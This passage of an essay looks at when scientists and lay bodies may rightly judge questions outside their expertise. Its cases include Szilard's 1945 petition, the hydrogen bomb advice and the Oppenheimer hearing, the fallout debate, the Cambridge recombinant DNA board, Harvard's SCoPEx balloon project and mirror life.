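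They also misjudged the public. They doubted that Americans would support using such a weapon first, and were certain that, once informed, Americans would back every attempt to make its use impossible. About two weeks after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Gallup found that 85% of Americans approved of them and 10% disapproved. Japan had just announced its surrender, which probably raised the approval figure.

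### Szilard's petition and the Chicago poll

The physicist Leo Szilard had served on Franck's committee, but in July he left the strategic arguments aside. In the letter he sent colleagues with his petition to President Truman, *Szilard petition, cover letter* (Szilard, 1945), he wrote that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He added that arguments from expediency needed a thorough analysis of the post-war world, which a short petition couldn't provide. Ballantyne recommends retreating to a narrower question as one response to trespassing, and Szilard did this, although he retreated from strategy to ethics instead of to physics.

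He also gave an unusual reason for scientists to speak. The American people did not know that they faced a choice, so those who worked on atomic power were "a sample of the population" and the only part of it able to form an opinion. On this argument, scientists could speak for an uninformed public because they knew the secret, not because of their scientific skill. Anyone else who had learned it would have had the same standing, and the scientists would lose theirs as soon as the news broke. The Gallup figures suggest that the scientists' views were a poor guide to what the public would think, even allowing for the effect of victory.

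The first version of the petition, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, was dated 3 July and gathered 59 signatures. It asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Szilard then softened it to win more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Seventy people signed, including Szilard and the eminent physicist Eugene Wigner, but also biologists, a metallurgist, a technician and several research assistants. That range does not weaken a moral appeal, since a junior chemist can judge the killing of civilians as well as a chief physicist can.

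The researcher Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found two later government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when their employment ended. Dannen concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, was already asking a British official for evidence that Szilard had been careless with secrets, in a letter now published as *Groves Seeks Evidence* (1945). The petition had no effect on the decision to use the bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which reproduces the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

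Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, refused to sign Szilard's petition. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), he wrote that the accident of having worked out "this dreadful thing" should not give its makers a voice in how it was used. He thought the people as a whole had to decide and needed the facts to do so, and the only cause he felt entitled to take up was ending secrecy. This position separates knowledge from authority, much as Estlund later did. But Teller departed from it in the same letter by adding that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to make the facts known.

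Compton had asked the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, to find out what the Chicago scientists wanted. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 ballots from about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled.

| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
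| Demonstrate the bomb in the United States before Japanese representatives, then offer a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

About 85% of the voters wanted something other than immediate use to the greatest military effect. But about 87% were willing to accept full use, either at once or after Japan had turned down another chance to surrender. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest, because it could mean an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base. The poll could therefore be cited both for and against the bombing of Hiroshima. The public did not have the results until 1948, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* first published them, according to Ptak (2008).

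### Technical and moral advice on the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of 1949, several American physicists and politicians pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over nuclear weapons work, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952) explained in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* that this committee of nine, chaired by Oppenheimer, existed by law to advise on "scientific and technical matters". Eight members met on 29 and 30 October. Before writing anything, they heard from the State Department, intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so they had input from people who worked on strategy when they judged the strategic question.

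The General Advisory Committee (1949) first described the design of the Super, which used an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, a much scarcer one. Theory could not show whether the deuterium would ignite. The only way to find out was to build and explode a device, perhaps many times. The members could not estimate the cost, and were unsure whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than existing bombs. These are reasons to hesitate over a crash programme, but hardly a case for abandoning the weapon, because the committee also put the chance of success within five years at better than even.

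The moral case rested on another technical fact. Adding deuterium made the explosion larger, and the only limit was what an aircraft could carry. A bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones would devastate hundreds of square miles, an area larger than any military target. Six members, including Oppenheimer, concluded that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never produce it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to tie American restraint to a pledge by other countries. The committee put these opinions in two annexes, which its covering letter described as attached to the report but not part of it. It therefore marked where its technical advice ended, though imperfectly, because the body of the report also objects to "exterminating civilian populations".

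Besides addressing physics and ethics, the majority made claims about strategy. They argued that building the Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, that existing bombs were enough for retaliation, and that holding back would set an example. These claims were the furthest from both the members' expertise and the moral questions on which any citizen has a right to an opinion.

The commissioners were just as aware of exceeding their role. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), their memorandum to Truman, they wrote that their part should be "more than that of experts" on cost and feasibility. Three of the five opposed going ahead. One of them, the physicist Henry Smyth, added that eight years of thinking about such questions had made him "keenly aware of my lack of special competence in this field". He acted on that doubt by suggesting that a decision against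 the bomb might need an early review if new attempts at international agreement failed.

Military leaders also trespassed beyond their expertise. General Omar Bradley, writing for the Joint Chiefs, held that the military considerations "decisively outweigh" any social, psychological and moral objections to the hydrogen bomb. Soldiers know a good deal about military considerations, but they aren't trained to judge how much weight moral objections deserve. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the bomb would continue, and in March, according to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

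The committee's technical forecast was sound. The design it had considered never worked, but in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, and the United States exploded a device of about ten megatons in November 1952. The majority had thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have such a weapon within a decade, but it had one in six years. The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, reviewed the episode after the report became public and concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, gave reason to doubt one part of that advice when he wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

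### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the government suspended Oppenheimer's access to secret information, citing his past Communist associations and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. A board of three, chaired by the university president Gordon Gray, heard about 40 witnesses the following spring. TIME's *A Matter of Character* reported that the board found him loyal and discreet but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The third member, a chemist, dissented.

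One of the majority's grounds was that Oppenheimer might have "departed his role as scientific adviser", as TIME quoted them, by using his influence where his convictions did not necessarily reflect technical judgment. This amounts to an accusation of epistemic trespass, which the facts only partly support. The commission had asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort, a question physics alone cannot answer, and he and his colleagues had labelled their moral views as separate opinions. He was less careful when describing this advice to the board. Under cross-examination, as recorded in TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he first said the committee had made clear that its opposition could not be unqualified or permanent, then conceded that the annex he signed had opposed the programme altogether.

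The board also thought that a scientist's advice should be free of emotional considerations. Oppenheimer's lawyers asked whether an adviser now had to guarantee that his views were "unaffected by his heart and his spirit". TIME granted that advisers can't work in a moral vacuum, but argued that no scientist should be able to use scientific authority to veto a weapon because of political misgivings. The worry is reasonable, because audiences may mistake a physicist's dislike of a bomb for a technical finding about it. But it doesn't fit this case very well, because Truman had read the advice and rejected it. Lawrence and Teller had also lobbied for the bomb on political grounds, and nobody questioned their clearances for it.

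Physicists objected to the Oppenheimer case mainly because of its effect on future advice. Physics Today printed a statement by Hans Bethe, president of the American Physical Society, in which the society's council warned that an adviser who feared later punishment might offer advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". The council declined to say whether Oppenheimer met the commission's requirements for clearance, because it was in no position to judge.

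The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) upheld the decision against Oppenheimer on 29 June by four votes to one, but the majority now based it on his character and associations. Smyth (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, was the only dissenter and found no support for the allegations about the hydrogen bomb. Thomas Murray, an engineer and businessman, voted against Oppenheimer for breaking security rules, but gave the best account of how to treat his moral advice. Murray (1954), in the same volume, wrote that Oppenheimer's opinions on morality had "no special authority" and that he had been right to voice them, because a scientist "is a man before he is a technician". On this view, a physicist's moral objection should be judged by the reasons behind it and never punished. In 2022 the US Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision,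 citing a flawed process.

### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

By then hydrogen bombs had become a public concern. In March 1954 an American test in the Marshall Islands was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected, and its fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a warning and sent it to leading scientists. Albert Einstein signed it shortly before his death in April 1955, and Russell read it to the press in London on 9 July.

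The manifesto's eleven signatories said that they spoke "as human beings, members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt". The Chicago scientists had appealed to secret knowledge, and Oppenheimer's committee to an official request. The signatories appealed to a stake that everyone shares. That stake entitled them to demand that governments renounce war as a way of settling disputes, because anyone who might die in a war may object to it.

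The Russell-Einstein Manifesto presented its eleven signatories as human beings rather than experts, but reporters came because of their prominence. Nine had already won Nobel prizes, and Russell had chosen them partly for that reason and partly for their differing politics. The manifesto also made a factual claim that required expertise, that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race, mainly through radioactive fallout. The signatories took some care to attribute this claim to the best authorities and to acknowledge that none of those authorities regarded the worst outcome as certain.

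The Russell-Einstein Manifesto was less careful in claiming that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". It describes no survey to support this, and Teller, who knew as much about hydrogen bombs as anyone alive, thought the United States needed better ones. Someone can also know how a bomb works without knowing whether a war would kill everybody. Later research has put more weight on smoke and famine than on fallout, but nobody had the evidence for this in 1955. The manifesto led to the first Pugwash conference in 1957, where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss the dangers, which was a better way to address questions of fact than collecting signatures.

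### Pauling, Teller and fallout

Linus Pauling, who had signed the manifesto, began a petition in May 1957, drafted with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. It called for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. It said that each test spread radioactive material over the whole world, and that any added radiation damaged people's health and would increase the number of seriously defective children in future generations. In January 1958 Pauling presented the petition to the United Nations with the names of more than 9,000 scientists.

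The petition's justification for speaking was the opposite of the manifesto's. The signers declared that "as scientists we have knowledge of the dangers", and that they therefore had a special responsibility to make them known. Some certainly had that knowledge, such as the geneticist Hermann Muller, who had discovered that X-rays cause mutations. But most scientists have no training in radiation biology, and a botanist or metallurgist who signed was telling the public something he or she had probably read in a magazine. If DiPaolo is right that trespassing is wrong mainly because it abuses listeners' trust, this claim to knowledge was the petition's worst fault, and would have been a fault even if everything the petition said about radiation had been correct.

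Pauling's own position was stronger. Whether to stop testing depended on at least these matters:

- how much radioactive material the tests released, and how it travelled through air and food
- how many cancers and mutations a small dose causes
- whether inspectors could detect a secret test
- whether a ban would make war less likely

Pauling was a chemist, but he knew something about inherited disease, having shown in 1949 that sickle-cell anaemia comes from an abnormal molecule of haemoglobin. His colleagues at the California Institute of Technology included the geneticists Alfred Sturtevant and Edward Lewis. In May 1957 Lewis argued in *Science* that leukaemia rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no sign of a safe threshold. A year earlier a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had concluded that any radiation reaching the reproductive cells does genetic harm. On genetics,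 then, Pauling had both of the things Ballantyne asks for, some knowledge of the field and support from people in it, and much of what he said repeated the specialists' view. He had nothing comparable on inspection or deterrence. When he began promoting vitamin C a decade later, the medical researchers disagreed with him.

Teller debated Pauling on a San Francisco television station on 20 February 1958. He said that nobody had proved any harm from the small doses of radiation from fallout, and that they might even be beneficial. He and the physicist Albert Latter, in print that year, compared the danger of worldwide fallout to being an ounce overweight or smoking a cigarette every two months. He also argued that more tests would lead to cleaner weapons and that the Soviet Union could cheat on a ban. Teller knew far more than Pauling about weapons, but much of his evidence was secret, so his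 audience couldn't check it. He was a worse trespasser than Pauling on the biology. He was right that the effect was unproved, but he had done no research in the field and had less support than Pauling from the scientists who had.

Later evidence supports Pauling's claim about cancer more than his genetic claim. In 2006 another National Academies committee judged that cancer risk most likely rises in proportion to dose even at low levels, although no study can detect the effect of doses as small as those from fallout. Decades of research on the children of atomic bomb survivors have found no clear increase in hereditary defects. In 2021 Meredith Yeager and colleagues reported no excess of new mutations in 130 children whose parents had been exposed to radiation from the Chernobyl accident. Animal experiments do show inherited damage, so some human effect is likely, but it is much smaller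 than people feared in the 1950s.

Neither man judged strategy especially well. The 1963 treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, which removed most of the fallout, but it did not lead to the disarmament Pauling had hoped for. The United States also kept improving its weapons, although Teller had told the Senate that the treaty would prevent this.

Much of the quarrel over fallout was about whether a government may impose a very small risk on everyone, including people in countries that its bombs do not protect. Teller could say that the added risk to any one person was tiny, Pauling could say that the tests would kill thousands, and both would be right. Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land estimated in 2006 that external radiation from fallout might eventually cause about 22,000 extra cancers among Americans alive in 1952, half of them fatal. The same people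 could expect some 60 million cancers from all causes. Biology could not settle whether imposing that risk was acceptable, and Teller's training in physics and Pauling's in chemistry gave them no better claim to answer the question than their viewers had.

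## Residents ruling on risky research in Cambridge and northern Sweden

People who live near a laboratory or launch site can object to an experiment being done there, even if they have no power over whether it happens at all. No town had a special claim to refuse nuclear fallout, because it reached everybody. In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made biologists at Harvard and MIT wait while a board of residents examined their work. In 2021, the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami organizations in Finland, Norway, Russia and Sweden, objected to a planned Harvard balloon flight in northern Sweden, and the flight never took place.

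### What the biologists feared

The Cambridge dispute began with an experiment in California. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to splice DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. As Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, a microbiologist named Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that if the altered bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might conceivably spread cancer. Berg postponed that step. Early batches of polio vaccine had already exposed large numbers of people to SV40 by accident, and the available records showed no change in cancer rates.

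By 1973 biologists had an enzyme that made it easy to join DNA from almost any two organisms. They called the product recombinant DNA, and began to worry about bacteria that might make toxins or resist antibiotics, as well as about tumour viruses. In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists worldwide to hold off on the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone complied, including those who thought the request unnecessary. The committee also called for an international meeting to decide what to do next.

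### Asilomar, by invitation

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg took suggestions for the guest list but made the final choice himself. He invited about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting was over. A few lawyers also attended. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four non-scientists wrote that their job was to tell the scientists how harshly society would treat them if a dangerous organism got out.

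The organizers of the Asilomar meeting kept human genetic engineering and the military uses of the technique off the agenda. GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Berg and another organizer, the virologist David Baltimore, have said that it succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. Ballantyne advises would-be trespassers to narrow their question in this way, and on that ground the decision is easy to defend. But it also meant that nobody at Asilomar was discussing whether the research should be done.

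Even the narrower question was partly outside the participants' field. Judging whether a new bacterium could start an epidemic takes knowledge of virology, bacteriology and the epidemiology of infectious disease, and Grace thinks the participants probably lacked much of this. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal infection, made the point more rudely. When a panel presented its proposed safety rules, he asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics. They admitted that they probably all had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a molecular biologist from Paris, was concerned that there were no ecologists with a global point of view.

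The participants also had a personal stake in the answer. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer, who had all taken part in the events leading to the conference, each noticed that biologists tended to think their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries about SV40 if they had threatened his own work.

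On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume the research, with stricter safeguards for experiments suspected of being more hazardous. Only four or five opposed the final statement, including Watson, who had signed the call for a pause seven months earlier. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

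That May, Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work but complained that they alone had imposed and lifted the pause. "They were making public policy," he said. "And they were making it in private." Members of Science for the People, a left-wing group that included molecular biologists, had made a similar complaint in an open letter handed out at Asilomar, which asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Scholars have criticized Asilomar as insular ever since, as Botelho (2019) notes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*.

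"In private" is a little unfair, since 16 reporters attended the meeting, and Berg thinks their presence kept it from looking secretive. But the reporters could only describe the decision. Kennedy made a better point about who lifted the pause. We have little reason to suspect the motives of scientists who stop their own work, because they are giving something up, but the decision to start again benefited the people who made it.

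### A city appoints a board

The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1, which needed only ordinary precautions, to P4, which needed the strictest containment. Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory. According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the university announced a public meeting among the classified advertisements of a local newspaper, in a notice that described renovations for research on animal cells and viruses but did not mention recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists opposed the plan, and scientists worried about its safety invited a city councillor to observe the university's discussions. In June a cover story in a weekly newspaper brought the laboratory to the attention of Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem.

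The city council held two crowded hearings. At the second, on 7 July, it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. It later extended the moratorium by three months. The council's authority came from public health law, which gave Massachusetts towns broad powers to prevent anything that might make people ill. Scheffler argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to make the hazard a public health matter for the people who lived around the laboratories. At Asilomar, it had been treated as something for scientists to manage in their own laboratories.

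The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. He chose residents, and in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) he explained why he had rejected two other kinds of board. On a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, he thought, the two sides would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He rejected a board of scientists because scientists were the ones disagreeing, and it would be very hard to find any with the necessary knowledge who had not already made up their minds.

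Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the members: the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease physician, a public health nurse who was also a social worker, a structural engineer, a businessman and former mayor, a former city councillor, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run an urban and environmental policy programme at Tufts University. The commissioner gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. According to Cambridge Day, none of the members had done biological research. But at least one had prior sympathies, since Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People.

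The board worked like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The witnesses included federal officials, prominent supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. Vellucci had demanded "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety, which nobody could honestly have given. The board instead used the criminal courts' standard of reasonable doubt. It concluded unanimously that P3 research could go ahead, with more precautions than the NIH required.

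The council turned almost all of the board's recommendations into law on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) began with the NIH guidelines and added several conditions:

- Every P3 experiment had to use bacteria or other hosts certified to a standard called EK2, which meant that they were weakened so as to be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.
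- Nobody could do experiments that the NIH considered more hazardous than this, which ruled out P4 work.
- Laboratories had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any had survived in the bodies of their workers.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a member of the technical staff and an outsider acceptable to the city.
- A new city committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

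The federal guidelines were conditions for receiving public money, so private companies could ignore them. The ordinance applied to everyone in the city.

The Harvard Crimson calls the new rules only slightly more stringent than the federal ones, while *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), written by two critics of the research, describes them as significantly stricter. Most of the extra conditions placed little burden on a well-run laboratory, but the limits on P3 and P4 work stopped some experiments. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city had forbidden research that he wanted to do and the NIH allowed.

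### How much one board can show

The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who favoured it, both praised the board's members. Their praise is better evidence that the board did good work than that of Krimsky, who had served on it, or of Park and Thacher, who wanted popular control of science.

According to Krimsky, the members noticed that many assurances of safety rested on analogies, evolutionary theory or a small amount of data, and some doubted that tests done under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. They also worried about diseases that might take years to appear, while the NIH guidelines concentrated on short-term risks, so the members asked the federal government to keep a register of laboratory workers. They didn't need to know how to splice a gene to raise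 these concerns. The board was arguably better qualified on one part of the question than Anderson's embarrassed panel at Asilomar, because it included a specialist in infectious diseases.

With hindsight, the decision to allow the work was right. None of the feared epidemics occurred, and the NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978. Fredrickson argues that we should not judge Asilomar by these outcomes, because nobody knew them at the time. The same applies to Cambridge, since a board that allowed a dangerous experiment and got lucky would have the same record.

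There are other reasons not to infer too much from the board's success. Its verdict agreed with what most molecular biologists believed, so we can't easily tell whether the members weighed the evidence well or deferred to the more polished side. A better test would be a case in which a lay board rejected the prevailing expert view and later research showed which was right. The board also had advantages that few towns could reproduce: about 100 hours for the task, a city manager who apparently chose its members well, and two great universities nearby whose scientists were willing to contradict each other in public. Park and Thacher thought such conditions rare. They also suspected that worldwide attention had pushed the members towards a moderate position.

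The board's task was also narrow, because Sullivan had asked it only about public health. The board acknowledged in its report that the controversy raised philosophical issues beyond that charge, but it still wrote that decisions about the risks and benefits of hazardous research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". George Church, a geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard in those years, says that the debate almost entirely ignored deliberate misuse. Neither the board nor the Asilomar conference examined it, though it may have been the most serious long-term danger.

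Some risks also extend beyond the city that rules on them. When a reporter asked about the danger to Cambridge, the chair of Harvard's safety committee replied that people visited from all over, and that if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". If the danger had been a global epidemic, nine councillors in Massachusetts would have accepted it on behalf of everyone else. They could not have prevented it by refusing, because the research could move elsewhere. Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who steered the ordinance through, told Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, that scientists who couldn't use their laboratories would work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took some of his gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.

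The rules did not drive biotechnology out of Cambridge for long, although many scientists had expected them to. In 1980 Biogen, a new company Gilbert had helped found, looked at several towns and preferred Cambridge, partly because the political battle there was over. Another firm gave up on neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, after 200 residents showed up to question its plans and the city considered banning the work. By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had passed regulations. According to the head of the second firm, Vellucci, the mayor who had tried to ban the research, promised in 1982 to "roast" the company in public but said privately that he wanted it in the city for its jobs and taxes. The evidence on safety had improved by then, but residents' views also depend on what they stand to gain.

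### A balloon over Kiruna

By contrast, the Harvard project in Sweden posed very little physical risk to the neighbours, but its purpose concerned the whole planet. The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a plan to study stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposed way to cool the Earth by spreading fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The project, led by the atmospheric chemist Frank Keutsch, would have sent a balloon to about 20 kilometres, released up to two kilograms of a material such as calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, and then flown instruments back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved. The measurements would have improved the computer models that researchers use to predict the effects of a large programme.

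The Harvard team planned its first flight for June 2021 from Esrange, a space centre near Kiruna in the Swedish Arctic. The flight would only have tested whether the balloon's gondola could steer and communicate, and would not have released anything. Esrange had launched hundreds of research balloons before. Its rockets and balloons come down on land where Saami herders graze reindeer.

Harvard set up an advisory committee for SCoPEx in 2019, which was unusual for such a small experiment. The chair, Louise Bedsworth, ran a California state agency that worked on climate and land use. Other members worked in climate science, environmental law, political science and risk analysis, a broader range of expertise than Asilomar had assembled. The committee's job was to examine the project's safety and legality and how the team should consult the public. But Harvard had appointed it when the team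 expected to fly in the United States, and it had no Swedish member when the team moved the flight to Kiruna.

In February 2021 the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee asking it to stop the project. They thought it remarkable that the team had made an agreement with the launch company before talking to the Saami, the Swedish government or Swedish researchers. They also complained that nearly all the committee's members were American and that none seemed to oppose the technology. Their main objection was to stratospheric aerosol injection itself, which they argued carried catastrophic risks, including rapid warming if a programme stopped suddenly, and could weaken efforts to end fossil fuel use. They saw no acceptable reason to conduct SCoPEx "either in Sweden or elsewhere".

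On 31 March the committee recommended that the team suspend the equipment test until it had consulted people in Sweden, including Indigenous people. The Swedish Space Corporation, which runs Esrange, withdrew from the flight at about the same time. That June the Saami Council, supported by more than 30 other Indigenous organizations, asked Harvard to abandon the project. No flight took place. Keutsch told the committee in 2023 that he was no longer pursuing the experiment, and Harvard announced its end in March 2024.

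### Refusing to host and refusing for everyone

Supporters of the research replied that the flight was harmless, and they were clearly right about the physical risk. The June test would have released no particles, and even the later flights would have released less chalk, by weight, than the sulphur a long-haul airliner emits. If neighbours can legitimately object to an experiment only because it might hurt them, the Saami Council had no legitimate objection.

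But the council objected to taking part in a programme whose purpose it rejected, and had not claimed that the balloon would hurt anyone. The owner of a hall can likewise reasonably refuse to rent it for a safe meeting. The Saami also have a stronger claim to be consulted than most neighbours. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which Sweden voted for in 2007, calls on states to consult Indigenous peoples to obtain their free and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. It is debatable whether a single balloon flight is such a project, but the team would have lost little by asking first.

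The council's argument also contained factual claims. Climate scientists broadly agree with one of them, that stopping a large aerosol programme suddenly would cause rapid warming. The evidence is mixed on another, that research of this kind makes people less willing to cut emissions. That is a question for psychology and political science, so it fell outside both the council's expertise in reindeer herding and the Harvard team's in atmospheric chemistry.

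A more serious reply is that people elsewhere have a stake in finding out whether aerosol injection works. It might spare hundreds of millions of people in hot countries from dangerous heat, and nobody asked them whether a group in the Arctic should block the research. They would not all agree, either. In a survey of more than 30,000 people in 30 countries, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, Chad Baum and colleagues found more support for such technologies in the global South than in the North. Yet in 2023 African environment ministers called for an international agreement against using solar geoengineering, the general name for cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight.

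The Saami Council seems to have had standing to refuse on behalf of the Saami but not on behalf of everyone. Its stake in its own land supported keeping the flight out of Kiruna, but not the words "or elsewhere", which amounted to a claim to decide for people it doesn't represent. In practice, the council couldn't block the flight elsewhere. Harvard could have looked for another site, as biologists did when Cambridge restricted their work, but the researchers chose to give up. The knowledge lost was also modest, because the 2021 flight would have tested propellers and the later ones would have studied a single small plume. If every possible host refused every experiment for similar reasons, the loss to others would be much greater.

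The Cambridge board and the Saami Council were in quite different positions, so it would be misleading to contrast them simply as a board that patiently examined the evidence and a council that wouldn't look at it. Cambridge had a law that let it stop the work for months, and it gave its board a specific question about public health that evidence could help answer. Nobody gave the Saami Council a question, a hearing or any time. It learned of a flight that others had already arranged, and could either object or say nothing. The Cambridge board had no mandate to reject the research because of its purpose, so we don't know whether it would have done so.

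A later case in California supports this reading. In April 2024 researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, to study whether such sprays could brighten clouds. They had not told the city council in advance. The city stopped the work and hired consultants, who found no measurable health risk to the surrounding community. In June the council, which had the evidence on safety, as the Cambridge board did, still voted unanimously not to let the work resume, partly because its members felt the researchers had not kept them informed.

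In August 2024 Sikina Jinnah and nine co-authors, drawing on the SCoPEx committee's experience, argued in *Science* that even small outdoor experiments need oversight for more than physical safety, because people care about where the research might lead. Public funders have begun to act on this. In May 2025 a British government funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate. The money covered five projects with possible outdoor trials, from thickening Arctic sea ice to exposing milligrams of mineral dust in the stratosphere and bringing it back. The agency promised to publish environmental assessments and consult local communities before any trial. Private firms have less reason to do so. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022 without asking permission, and in January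 2023 the Mexican government said it would prohibit such experiments. Another company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles.

### Asilomar at fifty and mirror life

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the recombinant DNA conference. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who spoke at the original meeting, recalled that scientists had queued for a payphone during breaks, mostly to tell colleagues at home what they had just learned (Central Florida Public Media, *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025). The new organizers invited ethicists, social scientists and security specialists as well as biologists, and put biological weapons on the programme. This corrected two of the omissions of 1975, but the organizers still chose the guests. GMWatch published a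 critic's question about what social function the gathering would serve.

One of the subjects was mirror life. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form, and a bacterium made entirely of reversed molecules might one day be possible. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that kill bacteria also depend on shape. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants while escaping much of what limits ordinary bacteria. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away.

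In some ways this was a better warning than the one of 1974. The signatories included immunologists, ecologists and plant disease specialists, so they covered much of what Anderson and Kourilsky had found missing at Asilomar. Several had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up that research, so they were arguing against their own professional interests. They also gave the warning well before anyone could do the experiment. But the central claim is a prediction about an organism that doesn't exist, and nobody can test it directly without creating the danger.

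The authors did not ask for a ban on mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But it is hard to decide where research should stop. At a conference in Manchester in September 2025, researchers debated whether to allow work on a mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins. It could make such drugs more cheaply, but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. How close it would bring researchers to a mirror bacterium is a technical question, but every town has an equal stake in how close they are allowed to come, because an organism that spread as the authors fear would not stay near the laboratory that made it.

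## Physicists judging the safety of their own colliders

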